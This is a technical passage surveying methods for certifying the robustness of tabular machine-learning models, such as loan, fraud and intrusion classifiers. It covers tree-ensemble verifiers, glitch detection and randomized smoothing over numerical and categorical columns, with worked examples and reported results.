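Each pair of leaves still meets this plane. For example, an applicant who is neither permanent nor temporary is self-employed, which is the point (0, 0, 1). But all three conditions together make the sum at most 0, so no applicant reaches all three leaves. A verifier that checks only pairs would accept this combination.

As with other models, certifying a tree ensemble without business rules gives a sound result, but it may be too cautious, sometimes seriously so. Devos and colleagues warn that combining paths that are logically compatible but break the rules of the data can produce extremely large outputs. They add these rules, including the one-hot rule and if-then relations between columns, to the logical formula.

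The merging method needs only a small change to handle categories. As it merges trees, it can keep a list of the categories still allowed and drop a combination when the list is empty. Ordinal encoding makes this change unnecessary because the trees' leaves are then intervals, but it introduces artificial distances between categories.

Relations between numerical columns take more work. A graph-based verifier would have to check each complete combination against the rules, by solving a linear program if the rules are linear. Veritas can discard a partial combination as soon as no permitted row fits it. This check is trivial for a limit on one column, such as age above 60, but a relation between columns requires solving a small problem at each step. The mixed-integer program represents only the interval that a value falls in, so a rule linking the loan and the instalment requires extra variables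 for the values themselves.

Verification is simpler if only one raw input, such as the loan amount, can change. With income, rate and term fixed, testing whether the instalment is below 380 is the same as testing whether the loan is below about 11,441, and testing whether the ratio is below 0.13 is the same as testing whether the loan is below about 11,742. Every threshold on a derived column becomes a threshold on the loan amount, so 700 tests split the loan range into at most 701 intervals to check. Apart from rounding, the result is exact and includes no impossible rows. If income can also change, a threshold on the ratio becomes a slanted line across the possible loans and incomes, and a rectangular grid is no longer exact.

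### Running times

In 2019, the merging method was a large advance. For 200 boosted trees trained to resist attacks on digit images, it took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the mixed-integer program. Chen and colleagues also tested it on ordinary boosted trees for tabular data, with the following average times per row.

| Data | Columns | Trees | Exact solver | Merging method | Share of exact radius certified |
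|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 20 | 0.06 s | 0.02 s | 86% |
| Forest cover | 54 | 80 | 355 s | 3.4 s | 79% |
| Web spam | 254 | 100 | 47 s | 0.4 s | 66% |
| Particle physics | 28 | 300 | 68 min | 1.3 s | 79% |

The number of columns alone is a poor guide to verification time, since the web-spam model has nine times as many columns as the physics model but was much faster to verify. A common shortcut, letting the solver's binary variables take any value between 0 and 1, worked badly. On the physics data, it took 50 minutes and certified only an eighth of the exact radius, which was itself only 0.0028 of each column's range. Robust training tripled the exact radius to 0.0084 but reduced accuracy from 76.0% to 70.9%.

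Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos measured more recent verification times in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. They ran an open-source solver on one processor core, using datasets that included census, German credit, malware and card-fraud data. For random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9, verification time grew exponentially, or at least as a large polynomial, with both depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees sped up the search for a suitable perturbation size by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000.

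Gerlach and colleagues report times of 0.1 to 1,000 seconds for their final models. These times appear to cover whole test sets of up to about 2,000 rows. If so, even a slow model took only around half a second per row. This is far less than the 68 minutes above, partly because they checked one fixed radius instead of searching for the largest. The radii were also small. On the fraud data, the radius was 0.00015, which would be a change of 1.50 in a monthly income with a range of 10,000.

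Even at that radius, the training method made a large difference. An ordinary random forest classified 77% of the fraud test set correctly but only 10% robustly. A forest trained in 2.5 seconds with Groot, which chooses splits with an attacker in mind, had the same accuracy and was robust on 76%. Forests of this type took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, so a lender that compares many candidate models will use most of its computing time on verification.

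### Glitches

A model can fail certification at some inputs without being defective. If a lender rejects incomes below 2,500, no certificate for an applicant earning 2,501 can cover a fall of 10. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) look for behaviour that is harder to justify. A glitch consists of three inputs that differ in only one column, where the output changes between the first and second and then changes back. For example, a university might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. The size of a glitch is the smaller of the two jumps in output, divided by the distance between the outer inputs.

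Searching for glitches separates real anomalies from ordinary thresholds better than a robustness check does. On diabetes data, Chandra and colleagues found 392 robustness violations near test points for one model. In 389 of them, the training data contained both labels in the same neighbourhood, so a change of decision was to be expected. They found only 23 glitches. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted risk fell and then rose again as a measure of cell deformity increased slightly, and three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

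Deciding whether a tree ensemble has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The tool Vikriti extends the mixed-integer program to three inputs at once. For each column, it searches the whole input space, so finding nothing proves that no applicant can encounter a glitch of that size in that column. On a model with 22 columns, it found glitches in 12 and ruled them out in the other 10, taking an average of 4.5 seconds per column.

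The tool handles up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 in most cases. Finding the largest glitch in any column is harder, and this search exceeded its 5,000-second limit for five of 15 models. The glitches the tool finds may involve impossible rows because the basic search includes no business rules. A lender would need to add its rules before treating a glitch as a fault.

### Counting sensitive regions

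Earlier tools could show whether any two applicants who differ only in, say, age receive very different scores. One such pair among billions of possible rows reveals little about the model as a whole. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, instead count the regions of the input space that contain rows with this problem.

In one example, two trees test one column against the thresholds 3 and 4 and another column against 2 and 3, which divides the input space into 3 × 3 = 9 regions. The model outputs −15 in one region and 70 in a region reached by moving the first column across a single threshold. If a difference of more than 80 counts as sensitive, these two regions are sensitive and the other seven are not.

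Real models have far too many regions to list, so the tool, XCount, estimates the number. With the settings used in the experiments, the estimate is guaranteed to be within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability. Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using models with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. It solved 1,552 within the limit of 30 minutes per problem, compared with 721 for the next best method. For models with more than 400 distinct tests, it solved fewer than half of the problems.

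Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. Such a rule would need careful wording, because every region counts once, whether it contains a thousand applicants, none, or only rows that break the lender's rules. A model could therefore meet the limit even if most real applicants fell into its sensitive regions. The size of a permitted change also depends on the model, because it is measured in thresholds crossed. If one model tests age every two years and another every ten, a change of one threshold covers a different range of ages in each. To compare the two, a lender would have to divide the input space using the thresholds of both models, as Naik and colleagues do when they compare models trained with different settings.

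## Adding random noise to numerical columns: what the number of columns does to the guarantee

Verifiers for trees and neural networks use the model's internal structure, so each new type of model needs its own method, and tabular foundation models do not have one yet. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Its certificate applies to the vote among those predictions, so a lender that wants the guarantee has to decide applications by that vote.

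### From noisy copies to a radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the version that most later work uses. This version adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every column. It then processes each input in four steps.

1. Classify a few noisy copies, typically 100, and pick the most common class.
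2. Classify a much larger number of new copies, typically 100,000, and count how many fall in that class.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound p. The true probability of the class is at least p, except with a small probability α, usually 0.1%.
4. If p is above one half, certify the class out to an L2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

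Suppose a model approves everyone who earns at least 2,500, and an applicant earns 3,000. With σ at 375, a quarter of the standard deviation of income, about 90.9% of the noisy copies stay above the threshold. Φ⁻¹(0.909) is about 1.33, and multiplying it by 375 gives a certified radius of 500, exactly the distance to the threshold. Estimating p from a sample reduces the certified radius to about 494 with 100,000 copies and about 360 with 200.

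The formula comes from a worst case. A change of L2 length δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all models that give the class a probability of at least p on the original cloud, the probability falls the most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This stays above one half as long as δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds for both boosted trees and language models.

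The model has to classify noisy copies of its inputs well, which usually means training it on noisy data. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

Making a prediction takes fewer copies than certifying it. The vote was too close to call for 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies, and for 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the system abstain by pushing the vote towards a tie without leaving the certified radius. For a lender, abstaining might mean sending the application to staff.

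### The limit set by the number of samples

Even if all n copies fall in the same class, the lower bound p is only α^(1/n), so the certified radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At α = 0.1%, this maximum radius grows slowly as n increases.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.83σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

A model that approves everyone is robust to any change, but with 100,000 noisy copies and income noise of σ = 375, its certificate covers only changes up to about 1,430. Raising σ increases this limit proportionally but reduces accuracy.

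Certification is faster for small tabular models than for image models. If a tabular model classifies 100,000 rows a second, a certificate takes about a second, while Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph.

### What the dimension results prove

Researchers often say that smoothing suffers from a "curse of dimensionality", meaning that its guarantees get weaker as the number of inputs d grows. Whether they do depends on how one measures distance. The Lp distance raises the size of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. (This p is unrelated to the probability above.) It equals the L2 distance at p = 2 and approaches the L-infinity distance as p grows.

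Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied a large class of noise distributions that treat every column independently and identically. They proved that, for p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to

1/d^(1/2 − 1/p)

or faster. For L-infinity distance this is 1/√d, so quadrupling the number of columns halves the radius. At p = 2 the exponent is zero and the dependence disappears.

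Gaussian noise already achieves the 1/√d rate, because an L2 certificate of radius R also covers changes of up to R/√d in every column at once. Other noise from the same class can improve on this rate only by a constant factor.

For L2 distance, Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, derived an upper bound that seems to contradict this. It covers all noise that is continuous and symmetric about the origin, so that any noise vector is as likely as its opposite. Let p again be the probability of the winning class, and let Ψ⁻¹(s) be the length that the noise vector stays below with probability s. The certified radius is then less than

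(5/√d) × Ψ⁻¹(p/(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷)).

An L2 certificate need not vanish as d grows, despite the factor 1/√d, because Ψ⁻¹ also depends on d. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d columns has a total length of about σ√d, which cancels the 1/√d. At p = 0.999, the bound is about 7.1σ for 30 columns and 5.0σ for the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture. With 100,000 copies, the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ is lower than both. The formula of Cohen and colleagues certifies 3.09σ at p = 0.999 for either number of columns.

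The bound shrinks only if the noise in each column shrinks as columns are added. Wu and colleagues plot the bound with σ = 1/√d, which keeps the total length of the noise at about 1. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does the same. Such a plot applies to a model that can tolerate only a fixed total amount of noise.

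Larger images can often tolerate more noise. A 224×224 image has 16 pixels for each pixel in a 56×56 version. Averaging 16 similar pixels cuts independent noise to a quarter, so the larger image stays recognisable with about four times as much noise in each pixel. Cohen and colleagues use this to explain why high resolution need not hurt smoothing.

### Tables have fewer columns than images have pixels

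The number of inputs is not the main problem for tables, which usually have far fewer inputs than images. An L2 radius of 1 guarantees an L-infinity radius of 0.18 for a table with 30 columns but only 0.0026 for an ImageNet picture.

To cover a change of 0.1 standard deviations in all 30 columns at once, a lender needs an L2 radius of 0.55, and therefore a σ of at least 0.14 with 100,000 noisy copies. Covering the usual image threat, a change of 8/255 in every colour value, takes a radius of 12.2 and a σ of at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full range of a pixel. The two σ values are in different units, but having fewer inputs is clearly an advantage for the table.

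The number of columns still matters when several can change at once. If an attacker can change k columns, each by up to its own limit, the noise in each column must be at least √k/3.81 times that column's limit. If the limit on income is 300, the noise in that column must be at least 111 when two columns can change and at least 431 when 30 can. A lender doesn't need to add noise to columns that nobody can change, and these don't count towards k. One-hot columns need a different kind of noise.

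### Unequal noise for unequal columns

A better explanation for weak tabular certificates is that the same amount of standardised noise can be tolerable in one column and too large in another. Suppose a lender approves people who earn at least 2,500 and ask to borrow between 10,500 and 13,500. The standard deviation is 1,500 for income and 6,000 for loan amounts, so noise with σ = 0.25 in standardised units has a standard deviation of 375 on income and 1,500 on the loan amount. If an applicant earns 3,000 and asks for 12,000, only 62% of the noisy copies are approved, mostly because the noise often pushes the loan amount out of its narrow range.

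Reducing the noise on the loan column to 600 raises the approval rate to 90% and, ignoring sampling error, enlarges the guarantee for both columns.

| Noise on income | Noise on loan | Certified change in income alone | Certified change in loan alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 1,500 | 115 | 460 |
| 375 | 600 | 475 | 760 |

With a separate noise level σ_j for each column, the certificate covers every change for which

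√((δ_1/σ_1)² + ... + (δ_d/σ_d)²) < Φ⁻¹(p).

This is a weighted norm with weights 1/σ_j. The region it covers is an ellipsoid that extends further in columns with more noise. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to other noise distributions and distances, and uses a trained network to choose the noise levels.

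They tested it only on images. Learning one set of noise levels for a whole dataset increased the certified L2 radius modestly and the volume of the certified region much more. The smallest σ_j determines the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid, so reducing the noise on the important pixels also shrinks the ball. This drawback matters less for a lender, which can choose noise levels in proportion to the changes applicants can make.

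Part of the weakness comes from the certificate, which uses only p. In the loan example with equal noise, the certified radius is 0.077 standard deviations, but the vote stays the same for every change up to about 0.175. The certified radius is smaller because the formula allows for a flat boundary in the worst direction, while the real approval region is a strip with corners.

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, argue that this loss of information explains the dimension limits, rather than smoothing itself. They prove that, for uniform noise and sharply curved boundaries, the gap between the certified value and the true one can grow as large as possible as dimensions are added. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they found that a slight increase in noise made the same answer more likely for nearly half of the correctly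 classified images. This cannot happen where the standard certificate for that noise is exact.

Their remedy is to test the model with several kinds of noise while leaving the vote unchanged. This can approximate the best possible certificate, but the number of noise distributions in the general proof grows exponentially with the dimension. The method might be worth trying on tables with few changeable columns.

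### Noise that depends on the row

The noise level could also vary between applicants. Those close to the approval threshold need low noise to keep the vote accurate, while those far from it could get a larger certificate with more noise.

Calculating the noise level separately for each row can invalidate the guarantee. The standard proof assumes that the original row x and the changed row x' get the same noise level, but here x' may get a different one. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) worked out how far the levels can differ before a certificate becomes impossible. With many columns, the total length of the noise hardly varies for a given noise level σ, so a worst-case model can use that length to give different answers at different levels.

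For a class probability of 0.999, the lower of the two noise levels must be at least 99.4% of the higher one for ImageNet and 95.3% for CIFAR-10. For 30 columns, the same formula gives about 57%, so if x gets noise of 0.25, a changed row with noise below 0.14 can't be certified. Tables therefore leave more room for this method than images do, but the formula gives only a minimum requirement, and the lender would also have to check how the noise level changes at every row within the radius.

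Using noise tailored to each image, Hong and colleagues report 73% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 1.5, compared with 36% for the best earlier method in their table. However, their proof requires the noise to be calculated from the clean image and kept fixed for all changed versions. A lender never sees the honest version of a form, so it cannot calculate the noise this way, and the 73% doesn't measure how well a deployed system would be protected. Some earlier methods store and reuse the noise levels, which keeps the guarantee valid but worsens performance.

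### Broken formulas, redundancy and denoisers

Adding independent noise to the loan amount and the instalment makes almost every noisy copy violate the formula that connects them. The certificate remains sound, but the model has to classify rows that could not occur. How much this lowers accuracy is conjecture, because none of these experiments isolates the effect.

A lender can avoid the problem by adding noise to the form and having the feature pipeline recalculate the instalment and the ratio for each noisy copy. The proof still holds because it assumes nothing about the model, and the certificate covers changes to the form. Noise can still produce a negative income, so the pipeline needs a fixed rule for values like this, such as replacing them with zero.

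Tables may also contain less redundancy than images, where neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Xia and colleagues exploit this redundancy by splitting each picture into two interleaved halves and smoothing them separately. If the winning class has probabilities p_1 and p_2 on the two halves, the certified radius is

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_1) + Φ⁻¹(p_2))/√2.

With 99% on both halves, the radius is 3.29σ, compared with 2.33σ for the whole picture at 99%. If one half falls to 60%, the radius is only 1.82σ. Splitting a loan application could have this effect, since only one half would contain the income. Splitting may do less harm in tables with many overlapping columns, but these papers give no evidence from tabular data either way.

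Image researchers can also remove noise before classification. Xia and colleagues describe denoisers based on diffusion models, a type of image generator, as a substantial advance. In the comparison by Hong and colleagues, the better of two denoising methods reached 66% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, while Cohen and colleagues' original method reached 43%. Columns differ between tables, so a denoiser trained on other companies' data may not help a lender much. This too is conjecture, because the comparison included no tables.

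### A test on network traffic

The most direct evidence on tabular data comes from *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, published in July 2026. It adds noise only to the columns that an attacker can set directly, such as the size of outgoing packets. These make up 14 of 25 columns in the CIC-IDS-2018 data, 25 of 82 in HIKARI-2021 and 27 of 83 in RT-IoT2022. The certificate covers any change within the radius, provided that only these columns change.

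The main experiments turn each row into text for an 8-billion-parameter language model, either LLaMA3 or Qwen3. On the first two datasets, training on noisy rows raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.05 from 14–57% to 68–100%.

The paper's largest reported advantage over adding noise to all columns is 72 percentage points, but that comparison uses a model trained with noise only on the attacker's columns. The table below gives a fairer comparison, in which each language model was trained with the same kind of noise used to test it. XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used kinds of boosted trees, were trained without noise. All figures are certified accuracy at radius 0.05 with σ = 0.25.

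| Data | Model | Noise on attacker's columns | Noise on all columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3 | 76% | 57% |
| | Qwen3 | 68% | 64% |
| | XGBoost | 53% | 73% |
| | LightGBM | 37% | 17% |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3 | 82% | 99% |
| | Qwen3 | 100% | 99% |
| | XGBoost | 67% | 73% |
| | LightGBM | 80% | 87% |
| RT-IoT2022 | LLaMA3 | 4% | 67% |
| | Qwen3 | 10% | 60% |
| | XGBoost | 74% | 3% |
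| | LightGBM | 67% | 18% |

Neither choice of columns is consistently better. The very low results for the language models on RT-IoT2022 came from too little training on noisy rows. Using four noisy copies of each training row instead of two raised these results to 76% and 69%, above the 58% and 52% for noise on all columns. The tree results also range from 3% to 87%, and they don't show how well trees could do after training with noise.

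Another control used models trained with noise on all columns and compared certificates for the attacker's columns with certificates for random sets of the same size. Average certified accuracy was 70% for the attacker's columns and 72% for the random ones, so the best reason to choose the attacker's columns is that the certificate then covers the actual threat. The tests used only about 40 rows per class and one training run per model, and the paper advises caution about differences of less than 4 or 5 points.

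The sampling ceiling also applies to these results, limiting the radius to 0.456 at σ = 0.25 with 200 noisy copies per certificate. The median radius was exactly 0.456 for LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018 and for both language models on HIKARI-2021. The number of copies limited these medians, so the true radii may be larger.

An attacker who can change each of the 25 controllable columns in HIKARI-2021 by up to 0.05 can move a row by an L2 distance of up to 0.25. At that radius, certified accuracy was 65% for LLaMA3 and 100% for Qwen3. If the attacker could change all 82 columns, the maximum distance would be 0.453, and all 200 copies would have to agree for the certificate to cover that distance.

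The attacker's columns also include on-off flags and categories. Switching a flag changes it by 1, which is above both the ceiling at σ = 0.25 and the largest radius in the paper's main results, 0.15. The paper argues that its certificates are conservative for flags because changes of up to 0.15 can't turn a 0 into a 1, but this also means that they don't cover an attacker who switches a flag. Noise of σ = 1 raises the ceiling to 1.83, enough to cover one switched flag, and Qwen3 reached that ceiling for at least half the rows in HIKARI-2021.

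The paper acknowledges that a fully rigorous certificate for mixed columns would need noise designed for discrete values, which it leaves to future work. It also excludes two common intrusion datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, because encoding their categories expands the first from 48 columns to 122 and the second from 42 to 193. This makes it unclear what the attacker's columns are.

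## Certifying changes to categories and numbers together

Two applications can differ in both categorical and numerical columns, for example when one applicant is permanently employed and the other is self-employed and earns less. Gaussian noise suits income but not employment type. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* codes network protocols and services as numbers to add Gaussian noise to them, but this creates artificial distances between categories, as ordinal encoding does.

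### Replacing categories at random

A more suitable kind of noise replaces categories at random. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) keep each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replace it with one of the other values, chosen uniformly at random. The prediction still comes from a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and every copy has a valid category in every column.

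Suppose the noise keeps the employment type 70% of the time and switches to each of the other three types 10% of the time. If an applicant changes from permanent to self-employed, the probability that a noisy copy is marked permanent falls from 70% to 10%, and the probability that it is marked self-employed rises from 10% to 70%. The probabilities of the other two types stay at 10% each.

| Employment in the noisy copy | Before the change | After the change |
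|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 70% | 10% |
| Temporary or unemployed | 20% | 20% |
| Self-employed | 10% | 70% |

Suppose the model approves 95% of the noisy copies before the change. The proof uses no other information about the model, so it must cover the worst case, in which the approvals fall mainly on copies that become rare. In that case, the model approves all the permanent copies, whose share shrinks from 70% to 10%, and all the temporary and unemployed ones, whose share stays at 20%. The remaining 5 percentage points of approvals are self-employed copies, which grow sevenfold to 35. The approval rate after the change is therefore at least 10 + 20 + 35 = 65%, which certifies the decision. If the model approved only 90% of the copies, the bound would be 30%, too low for a certificate. Certification requires an approval rate above about 92.9% before the change.

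Each further change multiplies the number of cases, but many of them are equivalent. In each changed column, the noisy value is the old category, the new one or another one, and the change multiplies its probability by 1/7, 7 or 1 respectively. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, group noisy copies by the product of these factors. For r changes there are only 2r + 1 groups, regardless of how many categories or columns the table has. Unchanged columns can be ignored because their noise is the same before and after. With the noise in the example, certifying two changes requires a vote of 98.9%, and certifying three requires 99.6%.

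Lee and colleagues grouped the copies by the number of replaced values across all columns, which gives up to (d + 1)² groups for d columns. For ImageNet photographs, the calculation took about four days for each combination of noise level and number of changes. Bojchevski and colleagues got the same certified accuracy, 54% for one changed value and 18% for seven, in 2.5 milliseconds. Lee and colleagues' method is still fast enough for most tables, since it took less than a second for small black-and-white images with 784 pixels.

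The number of categories still affects the strength of the guarantee. If employment had 100 types instead of four and the noise still kept the true type 70% of the time, certifying one change would require a 99.8% vote. Keeping the true type only 40% of the time would lower the required vote to 89.4%, but most of the copies would have the wrong employment type.

How much this lowers accuracy depends on the data. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* measures the loss for a filter that detects hateful combinations of text and image. Replacing a quarter of the words and word fragments at random reduced the share of examples classified correctly from 100% to 32%. The test used only examples whose classification depended on the text and image together, so they are unusually hard. Accuracy may fall less on a table where several columns carry overlapping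 information, but it could fall a lot on one where a single category decides most cases.

Tables whose flags are mostly off need different noise. If 20 of 1,000 flags are on and the noise flips each flag with a probability of 10%, it wrongly turns on about 98 flags. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore flip zeros and ones with different probabilities. On research papers described by the words they contain, flipping 10% of all values certified an average of 2.03 changes in either direction. Flipping 1% of the zeros and 60% of the ones certified an average of 9.99 removals or 3.38 additions. Separate limits for additions and removals are also useful when an attacker can only add or only remove.

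Random replacement gives stronger certificates for flags than Gaussian noise. Lee and colleagues certified the same network both ways on black-and-white images of digits. For two changed pixels, certified accuracy was 77.4% with the random-replacement calculation and 55.7% with the Gaussian formula.

### Noisy copies that break the rules

Replacing "permanent" with "unemployed" can produce an unemployed applicant with five years in their current job. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) proves that discarding such copies before counting the votes can make the usual certificate unsound. In one of its examples with Gaussian noise, the decision changes at a distance of 0.1, although the formula gives a certified radius of 0.19.

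The problem is that the share of discarded copies also changes when the input changes. Suppose the lender discards nine out of ten copies and the model approves 90% of the rest. The usual formula gives a radius of 1.28σ, but approvals make up only 9% of all copies and rejections 1%. Khilji and colleagues calculate the radius from these smaller shares, which gives a valid radius of 0.49σ.

Their results cover only noise in numerical columns. For mixed tables, repairing every copy by a fixed rule, as with negative incomes, is simpler. The rule could set time in the current job to zero whenever the employment type is "unemployed", and the usual certificate would still hold.

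### Why two separate certificates don't add up to one

Suppose a lender smooths employment as above and adds noise with a standard deviation of 375 to income. The model approves 95% of the noisy copies. The table shows how low the approval rate could fall after different changes, ignoring sampling error.

| Change | Lowest possible approval rate |
|---|---|
| Employment type only | 65% |
| Income only, by 375 | 74% |
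| Both | 40% |

The lender can certify a change to the categories or a change to the numbers, but not both together, because neither calculation covers the combination. Checking columns separately for a neural network has the same limitation.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, published in May 2026, gives a general counterexample with one numerical column and one categorical column whose noisy value is either a or b. The change leaves the probability of a the same and multiplies the probability of b by M. The worst-case model for the joint change approves copies with a up to some numerical cut-off c, but copies with b only up to c − (log M)/r, where r is the size of the numerical change and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Two separate certificates would use the same numerical cut-off for both categories, so they can miss this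 model.

The paper solves the joint problem directly. Let P₀(z) and P₁(z) be the probabilities of noisy category z before and after the change, and let γ(z) = P₁(z)/P₀(z). If several categories change, z stands for their combined values. For an approval rate of p, the method finds the one number t for which

Σ P₀(z) Φ( r/(2σ) + σ(log t − log γ(z))/r ) = p.

The lowest possible approval rate after the change is then

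Σ P₁(z) Φ( −r/(2σ) + σ(log t − log γ(z))/r ).

The worst-case model approves exactly the copies that become at most t times as likely after the change. The first equation sets t so that these copies make up a share p before the change, and the second adds up their share afterwards. Since only t is unknown, a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval. The computer repeats the calculation for every permitted category change and keeps the lowest result. With uniform replacement and equally many categories in each column, only the number of category changes matters. In the paper's tests, these calculations took less than a second per input, far less time than running the model on the noisy copies.

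In the loan example, the certificate covers income changes of up to about 617 if the employment type is fixed, but only about 212 if it can change as well.

In the census test described earlier, which used a linear model, certificates reached a radius of 1.9 with no category changes and at most 0.75 with two. The experiment was presented as a "sanity check", which is fair because it includes only one table and one very simple model. The results are reported as ordinary certified accuracy. About three quarters of the people in these data are in the lower income class, so a model that always predicted that class would score about 75%, whereas the linear model scored just over 30% at radius 1.9.

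Part of the drop would remain even with a perfect proof. Without noise, the exact radius of a linear model is its score minus the largest score decreases that the permitted category changes can cause, all divided by the length of its numerical weight vector. Suppose the score is 1.2, this length is 0.4 and the two largest decreases are 0.5 and 0.4. The exact radius is 3.0 with no category changes, 1.75 with one and 0.75 with two.

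The hybrid method can also be set up to certify only one type of decision. The safety filter in the paper flags an input if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, rather than a majority, look unsafe. A fraud detector could flag a payment if more than 1% of its copies look fraudulent. For numerical changes alone, this would extend the certificate for flagged payments by 2.33σ, but the detector would also flag more honest payments.

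*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) also combines two limits, one on the number of entities that change and one on the total size of the changes. This would suit a model that reads a customer's payment history when a fraudster controls only a few of the payments. However, the method uses only one type of noise at a time, either continuous or discrete. No joint certificate for categories and numbers newer than the May 2026 paper appears to have been published.

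### Certificates without noise on the categories

If only a few category changes are possible, a lender can avoid random replacement by adding Gaussian noise to the numbers only and calculating a certificate for every permitted combination of categories. If all the combinations lead to the same decision, the smallest of their radii is valid for joint changes. In the earlier example of eight columns with ten categories each, allowing one change gives 73 combinations, which take 73 seconds at 100,000 noisy copies each and 100,000 rows a second. Allowing two changes increases the time to about 39 minutes.

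Each of the 73 certificates needs a smaller error probability to keep the total at 0.1%. This lowers the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.69σ.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) presents a method that avoids both the sampling and the enumeration. It applies to ensembles of decision stumps, in which each column contributes its own score. For example, a lender might approve applications with a total score above 2.1.

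- Income scores 0.9 if it is at least 2,500 and 0.2 otherwise.
- The loan amount scores 0.8 if it is below 15,000 and 0.2 otherwise.
- Permanent employment scores 0.8, temporary 0.6, self-employment 0.5 and unemployment 0.1.
- The north scores 0.5, the south 0.4, the east 0.3 and the west 0.2.

The applicant earns 3,000, wants to borrow 12,000, has a permanent job and lives in the north. The noise has a standard deviation of 375 on income and 1,500 on the loan amount. Since the noise is independent in each column, the probability of each pair of income and loan scores is the product of their individual probabilities.

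| Share of noisy copies | Total score | After the worst category change | After the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.8% | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 8.9% | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2.1% | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.2% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The worst single change is from permanent employment to unemployment, which lowers every total by 0.7. The next worst is a move to the west, which lowers them all by another 0.3. As in the earlier exact check for stumps, the method takes the largest drops first. The approval rate is 99.8% with no change, 88.8% with one and zero with two. If income is the only number that can change, the certificate covers income changes of up to about 1,075 with no category change and 456 with one. With two category changes there is no certificate, because the lender would reject the application.

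In a larger model, listing every combination of scores would take too long. Horváth and colleagues instead go through the columns one by one and track the probability of each running total. They round the scores to a grid, typically of 100 values, so that many combinations lead to the same total. The rounding is part of the model, so the certificate remains valid. On images of digits, the method took about 0.0006 seconds per image. It has no sampling error, and its average certified radius was 33% larger than with 100,000 random copies.

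This speed depends on independent noise in each column. If the feature pipeline recalculates the instalment from a noisy loan amount, the noise in the two columns is no longer independent, and the calculation gives the wrong probabilities. A lender would have to leave out derived columns or add separate noise to them. The method also doesn't extend to ensembles of deeper trees.

Horváth and colleagues tested joint certificates on census data with eight categorical columns and credit data with seven. The table below shows balanced certified accuracy (the average of the two classes' certified accuracies) at L2 radii of 0, 0.5 and 1 in the numerical columns. The last row is for models that use only the numerical columns.

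| Categories changed | Census, 0 | Census, 0.5 | Census, 1 | Credit, 0 | Credit, 0.5 | Credit, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 74.1% | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 53.9% | 34.3% | 52.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 37.5% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 36.7% | 24.1% | 10.3% | 13.6% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Any number, none used | 74.9% | 42.4% | 14.5% | 56.1% | 33.3% | 9.7% |

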